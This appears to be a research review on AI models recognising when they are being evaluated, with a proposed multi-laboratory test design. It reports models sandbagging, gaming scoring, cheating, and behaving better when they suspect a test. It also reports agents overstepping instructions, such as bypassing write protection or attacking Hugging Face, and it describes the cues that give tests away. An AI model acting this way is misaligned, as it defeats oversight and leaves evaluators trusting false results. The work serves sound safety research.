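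A model's response also depends on which kind of test it thinks it is in. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from reasoning such as "the user is testing my boundaries". Qwen3 32B complied with requests 24–46 points more often when it reasoned that its ability was being tested. A study that counted both kinds of reasoning as recognition could find no average effect even if they had large effects in opposite directions.

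Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning. The Apollo Research and OpenAI study found that models acted covertly more often when remarks about testing were removed from their reasoning, and less often when such remarks were added. But Jonnalagadda (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing these remarks had little effect on open models. In Jonnalagadda's own draft report, an effect that first seemed to depend on the model saying it recognised the test did not appear in a replication planned in advance. The effect of a remark may depend on the model and the kind of test, so a result from one study shouldn't be assumed to hold for another system.

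### Changing recognition inside the model

*Steering* means changing a model's internal activity or weights to make an idea stronger or weaker. Researchers find a pattern linked to recognising a test, then add or subtract it. If steering changes only the model's recognition of the test, any change in behaviour should result from that.

Abdelnabi and Salem steered three open reasoning models. Before steering, QwQ-32B showed signs of recognising the test in 17.7% of its answers to their paired requests. Steering could reduce this to 0.8% or raise it to 57.9%. They saw no significant change in whether the models carried out the harmful task, either on those requests or on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

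Recognising the test changed how models behaved in an experiment where they had tools. In obviously fictional situations, models were more likely to carry out harmful tasks when they recognised the test more. In realistic situations the effect differed between models, and Qwen3 32B carried out about twice as many harmful tasks when it was steered away from recognising the test. The same test could therefore make one system look more dangerous than it is and another look safer.

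Developers have found that suppressing test recognition affects larger models too. In his talk, Hobbhahn said that Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that suppressing recognition modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator, with little effect on other behaviour. A commentary by thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it appears in tests. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with real users.

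Feng and colleagues found a more basic problem with steering experiments. They compared sentences that mentioned a test with other sentences in the same reasoning, and picked the 5,000 internal units whose activity differed most. They then held each unit's activity at the level typical of the other sentences. Across several models and benchmarks, how often models said they recognised a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less. Doing the same to randomly chosen units had little effect on these statements.

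QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs that originally contained no statement about a test. The loss of these statements explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. When the team repeated the experiment while protecting an internal pattern that directly promotes refusal, about half of the fall disappeared. That half of the apparent effect of recognition therefore came from interference with refusal itself. The rest could come from recognition that the model did not state or from another side effect.

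Earlier steering results may have the same flaw. For instance, steering Sonnet 4.5 away from "suspicious content" could weaken its caution as well as its recognition of tests. The experiments show that recognition and safe behaviour are linked inside some models, but they probably overstate how much recognising a test causes the safe behaviour.

### Strategic responses and sandbagging

A change in behaviour is strategic if the system makes it to influence the test's result. Explicit signs of this were very rare when Heidari and colleagues tested open models for honesty. Their automated grader had a separate category for strategic adaptation, and at most 0.2% of any model's answers fell into it. This figure would not include cases where a model adapted without mentioning it.

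A model can also adapt to a test to meet the researchers' expectations. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, made them better at detecting signs of a test. Steering one open model towards sycophancy also raised its recognition of tests about as much as steering it towards scheming. A model might misbehave in a test because it infers that the researchers hope it will. Its score would still be wrong, but there would be less reason to suspect a hidden plan.

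For capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Experiments with models trained to underperform show that sandbagging is possible and hard to detect, but not how often it happens without such training. In 2024 Apollo Research found that some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions without being trained to, after reading a document saying that a high score would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. This shows that models can sandbag when a test gives them a reason to, but not that they do so in ordinary tests.

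There is some evidence that models don't generally sandbag. When Feng and colleagues suppressed models' recognition of tests, accuracy on tests of general ability didn't change. If the models had been holding back because they recognised those tests, their scores should have risen. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared exam-like prompts with everyday ones for the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The exam-like prompts made the model's reasoning longer but did not consistently make it more accurate.

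Neither experiment tested dangerous abilities, which a model might be more likely to hide. Few models are known to sandbag without being trained to, but this is only weakly reassuring because the auditors in the sandbagging game often failed to identify models that were trained to sandbag.

### Exploiting the scoring

A system may also exploit the scoring, for instance by looking up the answers, which usually raises its score, whereas sandbagging lowers it. It can do this without recognising the test, though recognition may prompt it to start looking for the answers. Training can also teach a system to think about its grader. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research on *metagaming*, or reasoning about how a task is scored and monitored. This reasoning appeared in OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning intended only to improve its abilities.

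METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can affect a test result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Treating cheating as success rather than failure raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust.

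Exploiting a test can also cause harm outside it. METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored.

### What reports on newer models say

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's recent cards treat test recognition as a continuing problem. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes "concerning hints" related to it, and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated recognition than in earlier models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, recognised tests and reasoned about being graded at significant rates, and that it did not always state either.

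These are developers' assessments of their own products. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card underestimates test recognition, partly because reading a model's reasoning misses whatever the model leaves out. The review also points out that most of the automated evaluators came from the same model family as the model being tested. Their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

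Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a verdict on whether the model was aligned. According to Heidari and colleagues, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered its results unreliable. Withholding a verdict was probably more useful to readers than a reassuring score, though a model that recognised the tests without saying so would not have triggered the same warning.

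None of the experiments above tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. Much of the work on causes uses small or older open models, because researchers need access to a model's internals to change them. It is therefore uncertain how strongly recognition affects the newest systems. But newer models from the same developers have generally been better at telling tests from real use, so a laboratory should assume that Opus 5.5 and Astra can often do so too.

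## Why laboratories can agree and still be wrong

If a system behaves better in runs that it recognises as tests, its score depends on how often a laboratory's set-up gives the test away. A simple model shows the effect. If *d* is the share of runs in which the system recognises the test, then

observed failure rate = *d* × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *d*) × (failure rate when it does not)

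Suppose an agent leaks private data in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 10% of all other runs. If it almost never mistakes real work for a test, it leaks data in about 10% of runs in ordinary use.

| Laboratory | *d* | Reported failure rate | Shortfall from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1, with its own set-up | 0.2 | 8.2% | 1.8 points |
| Laboratory 2, with its own set-up | 0.8 | 2.8% | 7.2 points |
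| Every laboratory, with a common set-up | 0.9 | 1.9% | 8.1 points |

If laboratories 1 and 2 each made 500 runs, they would record about 41 and 14 failures. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the coordinating body would look for an error. It might never find one, because both laboratories could have run the test properly.

Three laboratories using the common set-up, with 500 runs each, would record about 28 failures in 1,500 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3% to 2.7%. More runs would narrow the interval around the wrong figure, and nobody would have a reason to look for the error.

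In ISO's formula, recognition gives laboratories 1 and 2 a shared bias, δ, of 4.5 points, and each laboratory's own bias, *B*, is 2.7 points in one direction or the other. With the common set-up, δ is 8.1 points and *B* is zero, so the results look better because they agree more closely, but they are further from the truth.

The usual checks could even make matters worse. Suppose four laboratories use the common set-up and report 1.9%, while a fifth builds its own, with a *d* of 0.2, and reports 8.2%. An outlier test would probably flag the fifth laboratory, and the coordinating body might discard the most accurate result. A frozen reference model wouldn't help if it was too old to recognise tests, because it would score the same at all five laboratories.

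The model simplifies a good deal by treating recognition as all or nothing and assuming that the two failure rates are the same everywhere. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since some AI models misbehave more in scenarios they take to be fictional. If the two rates were swapped, laboratories with a *d* of 0.9 would all report a failure rate of 9.1% for an agent that fails 1% of the time in ordinary use. If recognition didn't change behaviour, *d* wouldn't affect the reported rate.

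### How a shared protocol can give a test away

A shared protocol brings the values of *d* closer together, because every laboratory gives the system much the same test. It doesn't have to raise them, since a protocol that looked exactly like ordinary work would lower *d* everywhere. But the features that make a test easy to share, such as fixed wording and standard tools, may also make it easy to recognise. The evidence for this is reasonably good for wording and much weaker for the other features.

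Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, took 200 prompts that six small open models confidently classed as tests and had another model replace test-like phrases with everyday equivalents. The six models then classed an average of 48% of the prompts as real use. Rewriting of any kind may cause some of this change. When Nayan and colleagues gave 36 models neutral paraphrases of questions about whether they were under a developer's oversight, 13 became significantly less accurate, and the paraphrases pushed different models in opposite directions.

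A small model can rely heavily on a few phrases to recognise a test. In Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the tokens in a prompt accounted for about 70% of the signal that the prompt was a test. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the figure was about 45%, and rewording prompts changed its answer less often. Removing the obvious phrases may therefore not stop larger models from recognising a test.

These experiments show that wording affects recognition, but not that repeating the same wording at ten laboratories increases it. A model normally retains nothing from one run to the next. Repetition could matter if transcripts or the protocol entered the training data of later models, which is plausible but has not been measured.

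There is some indirect evidence that models recognise published tasks. Singh and Chaudhary sorted the reasons models gave for classing a prompt as a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models with around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while remembering a known benchmark and reasoning about the prompt's purpose together made up about 35%. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A firmer test would compare how often models recognise published and unpublished tasks of the same kind.

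The evidence on tools is also indirect. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises the signs of a test that Needham and colleagues identified, including special terminology, unusually formal exchanges and tools for submitting an answer. Few real users give an agent such a tool, but tests that include one probably differ from real use in other ways too. Only an experiment that changed the tool alone could show how much it matters.

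The effect of a common software framework is mostly conjecture. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) counted 57 frameworks for running evaluations, so the field hasn't settled on one. But laboratories that test together often share a framework, as the government institutes did when they used Inspect for their 2025 cybersecurity tests. Every site could then have the same default instructions and tool names. This effect can at least be measured, since software released by Li and colleagues can estimate how recognisable any Inspect-compatible test is.

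Test designers have a good reason to accept the risk. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in one purpose-built scaffold instead of in products such as Claude Code. Those products change between releases, so nobody could reproduce a score after an update, and the score would partly reflect the product's engineering. The shared scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but the agent works in surroundings that its real users never see.

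### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests. In an approval test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected such a test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars, from model years 2009 to 2016. In the model above, *d* was close to 1 in every laboratory and close to 0 on the road.

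Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired their group at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The table shows emissions of nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre, for which the legal limit was 0.043.

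| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory approval cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

The published results didn't name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. Vehicle A emitted 28 to 68 times as much on these routes as in the laboratory, and Vehicle B 22 to 51 times as much. The laboratory cycle includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the road tests began with a warm engine, so a comparison under equal conditions would probably have shown a larger gap.

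Thompson and colleagues ran the portable equipment alongside the approval laboratory's instruments while Vehicle B drove the standard cycle. It measured 0.015 g/km and the laboratory measured 0.018, so the equipment doesn't explain the difference between laboratory and road results. Vehicle C stayed close to the limit on most of these routes, which shows that it was possible. But it emitted nearly ten times the limit in the hills, so a car may emit more on the road than in the laboratory because the road is harder, even if it hasn't recognised the test.

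Thompson and colleagues didn't know why the other two cars did so badly. They suggested that Vehicle B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving the fluid that cleans its exhaust. They took the laboratory results as further confirmation that both cars were "operating as intended". Federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation from Volkswagen, which admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings for approval tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

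### Reference vehicles and road tests

Emissions laboratories already checked each other by sending round a reference car, usually called a golden vehicle, and comparing the results. *Particle Measurement Programme (PMP) Light Duty Inter-laboratory Exercise* describes one such comparison, in which nine laboratories in the European Union, South Korea and Japan tested the same Peugeot 407.

A later exercise shows that the method can identify a laboratory whose measurements differ from the others. *Inter-Laboratory Correlation Exercise with Portable Emissions Measurement Systems (PEMS) on Chassis Dynamometers* (2018) describes how eight Italian laboratories tested the same petrol car in 2017. They used fuel from the same batch, and the first laboratory tested the car again at the end to check that it hadn't changed. A reference set of portable equipment travelled with the car. One laboratory's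 own flow meter differed from the reference meter by 11% on average, while the others stayed within 5%. Leaving that laboratory out reduced the average difference in carbon dioxide readings from 5 g/km to less than 1 g/km.

Reproducibility for nitrogen oxides was 23–31%, much smaller than the gap Thompson and colleagues found. But a reference car can't expose software that recognises the test. If the organisers had sent round one of Volkswagen's diesels, every laboratory would have measured low emissions, and their close agreement would have seemed to confirm the result.

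Road testing can expose such software because it measures the car in ordinary use. European regulators were preparing to require it before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using European data that came almost entirely from participants in a European Commission working group on road tests. Since 2017, the European Union has required tests with portable equipment before approving new car models. It also planned road checks of cars already on the market from 2020, and independent laboratories would need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation to carry them out. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the US EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software.

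Greater realism makes results harder to compare. Vehicle A emitted 0.41 g/km on one motorway trip and 0.81 on another over the same route, because the second trip was in rush hour and the car's soot filter was cleaning itself. If two laboratories had each made one of these trips, they could easily have suspected each other of a mistake. The Italian exercise suggests a partial solution, which is to put two sets of equipment on the same car during the same trip. Traffic and driving style then affect both sets equally, so any difference between their readings comes from the equipment.

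### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison with Volkswagen fails mainly because its engineers wrote the software on purpose. Investigators could look for a second set of engine settings and ask who had ordered it, and in 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three crimes. In most of the AI experiments, test recognition came from general training, without anyone deciding that the model should behave differently in a test. There is no separate code to find or delete, and the developer may not know about the change. A developer could deliberately train a model to do well on a known test, which would be much closer to what Volkswagen did, but a model's ability to recognise tests is not evidence that its developer did this.

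Road testing also has no exact equivalent for AI. Driving a car through Los Angeles is ordinary use, but a realistic test of an agent only imitates ordinary use, and the agent may recognise it as a test. To match the road tests, a laboratory would have to study the agent's work for real users, which raises questions of privacy and consent. It would also have to decide what counts as a failure. Emissions laboratories can calibrate their instruments with a gas of known composition, but an AI laboratory has to rely on graders who sometimes disagree.

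### Matched mice in three laboratories

Experiments on mice show that laboratories don't always agree even when they share a protocol. In 1999, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek published a comparison of three North American laboratories that tested mice of the same inbred strains, within which animals are almost genetically identical. The researchers matched everything they could think of. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* mentions that the supplier shipped the animals to all three sites on the same day and that the experimenters wore the same kind of gloves.

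The laboratories ran six tests, including how far a mouse walked in an open box, how well it balanced on a turning rod and whether it preferred alcohol to water. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the effects as partial omega squared, which estimates how much of the variation a factor explains after allowing for the others. The effect of the laboratory alone was 0.16–0.33 for activity in the open box, body weight and behaviour in a raised maze.

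For some tests, the difference between strains also depended on the laboratory. The size of this effect was 0.21 for the number of times a mouse entered an arm of the maze. Subtracting each laboratory's average wouldn't remove the effect.

Some of the results from mice were still useful. Genes accounted for 30–80% of the variation, according to *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity*, and several known differences between strains reappeared. Small genetic effects were the least reliable. Crabbe and colleagues warned that experiments on mutant mice might give results that were "idiosyncratic to a particular laboratory".

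Some researchers concluded that laboratories should standardise less. Hanno Würbel, who studies animal behaviour, calls the opposite belief the "standardization fallacy". *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* explains the argument that strict standardisation makes a test more sensitive but ties its result to one set of conditions. If mice in one laboratory are all the same age, live in identical cages and meet the same experimenter, the result may hold only for mice like them. The proposed remedy is to vary such conditions in a controlled way within each experiment.

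### Does deliberate variation help?

Deliberately varying the experimental design has had mixed results. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, Richter and colleagues ran one standardised and one varied design in each of six laboratories. Variation tended to make the results more reproducible, but the improvement was too small to account for the large differences between laboratories.

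In Giessen, mice of one strain stretched forward cautiously more often than mice of the other, while in Munich they did so less often, and three other laboratories found no difference. The Giessen and Munich results were both statistically significant, so either laboratory could have published a confident conclusion that the other's results would have contradicted. For most measures, however, the laboratory changed the size of the difference between strains rather than its direction.

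The choice of which condition to vary seems to matter. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* reports a benefit from testing animals at different times of day. But von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022) found in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* that using several experimenters in each laboratory didn't make the results more reproducible. The experimenters within a laboratory probably differed less than the laboratories did, so changing the experimenter captured too little of the variation between laboratories.

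Supporters of standardisation also argue that uniform animals remove one possible explanation for a result, make it easier to compare institutes, and let researchers use fewer animals. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* discusses a proposal to give laboratory mice the same gut microbes, which can affect the outcome of an experiment. *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability*, however, argues that standardisation may increase the differences between studies by reducing those within each one.

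### Less variation or wider conclusions

AI laboratories must also choose how much to vary their test conditions. Less variation makes faults easier to find, as the institutes saw with their mathematics scores, but it also removes the evidence about whether a result would hold under other conditions.

Suppose five laboratories test the agent that leaks private data. If they all use the same version of the tasks, and the agent recognises it as a test 90% of the time (*d* = 0.9), they all report 1.9%. If each laboratory instead writes its own version, *d* might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the laboratories would report 1.9%, 3.7%, 5.5%, 7.3% and 9.1%. The average of 5.5% is still well below the 10% seen in ordinary use, and a standard deviation of 2.8 points makes the test look unreliable. But the spread shows that the failure rate depends on something in the set-up, which readers could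 not tell from five identical results.

The coordinating body couldn't tell whether the versions or the laboratories had caused the spread, because each laboratory used only one version. Mouse researchers avoid this problem by varying the same conditions within every laboratory. If all five AI laboratories used all five versions, each would get an average of about 5.5% and roughly the same range across versions. The estimate for each version would be less precise, because a laboratory with 500 runs would have only 100 for each. At a failure rate of 1.9%, it would expect about two failures in those 100 runs.

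Laboratories face the same choice between fixed and model-specific questions when they measure how well models recognise tests. Using the same questions for every model can make the comparison unfair, even though it seems the fairest method. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set could lower a model's recognition score (AUROC) by up to 0.08, so they chose the questions that worked best for each model.

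The mixed results from mice also suggest that AI laboratories should choose carefully what to vary. Changing the temperature setting would reveal little about an agent that recognises a test by its tools. Rewording the test in five ways wouldn't help either if the agent recognised every version, because the laboratories would agree as closely as before.

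## Designing tests for a system that may recognise them

A coordinating body can get the benefits of both standardisation and variation by dividing the test into a fixed core and a varied part. This design is a proposal rather than an established practice, though experiments support several parts of it.

### A fixed core and a varied part

In the fixed core, every laboratory runs the same tasks with the same prompt, tools, settings and grader. If one laboratory's results differ from the rest, the coordinating body can look for a fault in that laboratory's set-up. If the results agree, the laboratories probably ran the test consistently, but the system may have recognised the test at every laboratory.

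In the varied part, each laboratory writes its own version of the test, changing the wording, the tools and the setting, such as the company where an agent supposedly works. Every laboratory then runs all the versions, to separate the effect of the version from the effect of the laboratory.

If the failure rate differs between versions in the same way at every laboratory, some difference between the versions affects it. Recognition is one possible cause, but one version may also make the failure more tempting. If the rate is the same across versions, the result may hold beyond them, or the system may have recognised every version equally often.

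The protocol should therefore limit what can change. If the laboratories are testing whether an agent leaks private data, they could move the agent from a bank to a clinic or give it a different email program, but the data should be equally easy to find and leak in every version. Such a rule is easy to break by accident. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated research tasks run by another AI model. That model sometimes turned a task about improving mathematics into one about solving homework problems, which some of the tested models refused to do.

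The scenarios Souly and colleagues built also suggest a good way to organise the changes. Each scenario combined four factors, including the research goal and whether the tested model worked alone or with a user, so they could change one factor without changing the others.

Before the main test, the coordinating body can run every version of it on an old frozen model that rarely recognises tests. If that model fails much more often on one version, that version probably differs in more than appearance. Nayan and colleagues also recommend null controls, which are changes that shouldn't affect the result. If a neutral rewording changes the failure rate a lot, the laboratories should hesitate to attribute differences in failure rate between their versions to recognition.

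### Dividing 1,000 runs among five laboratories

| Part | Runs per laboratory | Total runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 60 | 300 | Finding faults at individual laboratories |
| Varied part | 24 on each of 5 versions | 600 | Finding out whether the result depends on the version |
| Reserve | 20 | 100 | Following up surprising results |

The varied part gets the most runs because laboratories can do much of their fault-finding with a frozen reference model, which they can run as often as they like.

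The agent leaks private data in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and 10% of other runs. If it recognises 90% of the core runs, the 300 core runs will include about six leaks, or roughly one per laboratory. That is too few to compare laboratories, so the coordinating body should compare something more common, such as how often the agent finishes its job. But if the agent finishes about half the time, chance alone could produce a gap of 18 points between two laboratories with 60 runs each. The coordinating body can therefore use the core to find a badly broken set-up, but it needs the reference model to find smaller faults.

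If the agent recognises the five versions in the varied part 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, the laboratories would expect about 11 leaks in the 120 runs of the least recognisable version and about two in the 120 runs of the most recognisable one. This difference would suggest that the version affects how often the agent leaks, but it wouldn't give a precise failure rate for any version.

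Spending all 1,000 runs on the core would give a more precise figure, but it would still be about 1.9% instead of 10%.

The laboratories can use the reserve to repeat a version with an unusually high failure rate. They should report the new runs separately, because part of the original high rate was probably luck. A group with inexperienced laboratories may need a larger core, while a group that has already worked together successfully can put more runs into the varied part.

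### Making simulations more realistic

Varying the test helps little if the system recognises every version. Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways a system may recognise a test. The environment may look artificial, for instance because a tool returns an obviously fake result, or the task may be one that a real user would rarely set.

The researchers improved the environment by copying the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They then recreated ordinary tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and most did worse than chance. But the models rated simulated tasks with an opportunity for sabotage as more test-like than the staff's real work. A believable environment doesn't stop an unusual task from looking like a test,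 which fits the finding of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* that the plausibility of the task matters most.

Recognition may distort a test's results less when the task itself causes it. If real users sometimes set the same unusual task, the system will probably suspect a test then too, so the laboratory's result will still be a fair guide to how it behaves with those users.

The best recent experiment on realism is in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. Before each step, the auditor drafted four possible actions. It revised each draft twice, each time after criticism from a copy of the tested model. The copy then picked the draft that looked most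 like real use.

To measure realism, the team showed the tested model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is how often the model chose the test transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

| Tested model | Realism win rate before | Realism win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
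| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

With a variant of the method, the average score for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 10 to 18 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 23 to 36 for Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.7 it rose from 14 to 16, an increase that could be due to chance.

These results show that greater realism can change what a test finds, but they don't show that the models had been behaving well because they recognised the original tests, since the realistic tests also made different requests. Sonnet 4.6 refused requests in the original tests that were explicitly harmful, as many were, but often went along with requests in the realistic tests, where the harm was hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the original tests was mostly drastic action that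 nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic tests didn't include the situations that had triggered it.

Greater realism can also make a system look safer. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work on Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero.

The method uses a lot of computing. With a similar amount, the auditor could have taken 235 turns instead of 30, and these longer tests found more concerning behaviour, though they were less realistic. A laboratory that wants to find the worst behaviour may do better with longer tests, at least while models rarely game them. The realistic tests also drifted from their instructions, most of all for GPT-5.5. The tested model helps to shape its own test, so it could in principle steer the auditor away from its weaknesses. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign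 of this, but they didn't investigate it.

A simpler measure is to run the tested model inside the software its real users have. For coding tasks, this raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. It did not reduce how often the models mentioned tests.

### Starting from real records

A laboratory can build tests from records of real use instead of imitating it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team took conversations between users and a released model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies.

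The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

The traditional tests included two that OpenAI had never published, and the model recognised them just as easily. It seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Sealed or newly written tasks therefore stop a system from memorising the answers, but not from recognising a test. They are still worth the time experts spend writing them and replacing any that leak, but the writers should also avoid the usual layout of a test.

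Starting from real records gave useful but imperfect forecasts. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Yet for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

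The method also tends to miss rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. Agents are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation.

Most test laboratories don't have a developer's private records, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were still right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less.

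*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes tests of coding agents built from 100 public recordings of people working with an agent. Lim and Neo cut each recording partway through, and an auditor model continued it towards a situation that might lead the tested model to exceed its instructions. In one situation, the agent's password failed, but a colleague's password was in a nearby file.

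A separate AI judge compared some of the continued sessions with other real sessions. It chose the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, the recordings they came from 43% of the time, and sessions the auditor had invented from the start 29% of the time. In 900 tests, no model stated outright that it was being tested, though in five a model seemed unsure. The tests still revealed differences between models. Kimi K3 kept getting round a file's write protection after being explicitly told not to, while the other two models stopped.

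The method suits a group of laboratories because they can all use the same public recordings. But the realism check covered only ten of the 100 recordings, and Lim and Neo counted only recognition that was explicit in the models' output. Later models may also have been trained on the recordings.

### Measuring recognition at every laboratory

Each laboratory should measure recognition in its own runs, since some set-ups may reveal the test more clearly than others. It can count how often the system mentions a test, or ask a copy of the system after each run whether that run was a test. Both methods are easy, but they can give opposite results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the newer Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but when the institute asked afterwards,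 the share of tests that the model identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

Laboratories should report both how often the system mentions unprompted that it may be in a test and how often it says so when asked. Unprompted mentions undercount recognition, and asking can prompt a suspicion that the system didn't have while it was working.

Laboratories also have to agree on how to count mentions of a test. In Petri, the auditor can go back and try a different approach if the tested model mentions a test, so one run may contain several conversations. Souly and colleagues report separate rates for the last conversation, any conversation and the average over all conversations. Whether the model can reason before it answers also matters. In their scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test 26.5% of the time without reasoning and 36.3% with it.

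Internal measurements could in theory detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, but they need access to the model's weights and aren't yet reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested them on a model trained to output a special symbol when it recognises a test. The researchers tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared, using ten probes, 22 measures from a tool that translates the activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity. None worked reliably, even though the signs of a test were fairly obvious.

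Laboratories with access to a model's internals can also use steering to suppress its recognition of the test, but steering may weaken refusal directly or damage the model in other ways. Strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty answers in tests by Heidari and colleagues. If behaviour changes a lot after steering, the laboratory should build a more realistic test and check whether the change appears there too.

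An easier check needs no access to the model's internals. The laboratory adds a note to some runs telling the system that it is being tested, then compares the results with those from runs without the note. *Value Leakage* examined whether models' own values bias their answers, and found that such a note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. However, the note may simply make a model more careful. Unchanged results aren't always reassuring either, because the system may have recognised the test without the note.

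### Estimating the failure rate without recognition

If laboratories measure how often the system recognises the test, they can estimate how often it would fail if it never recognised it. Suppose one laboratory finds that the system recognises the test in 20% of runs and fails in 8.2%, while another finds recognition in 80% and failure in 2.8%. The failure rate falls by 0.9 percentage points for every 10-point rise in recognition. If that relationship is linear, the system would fail in 10% of runs if it never recognised the test.

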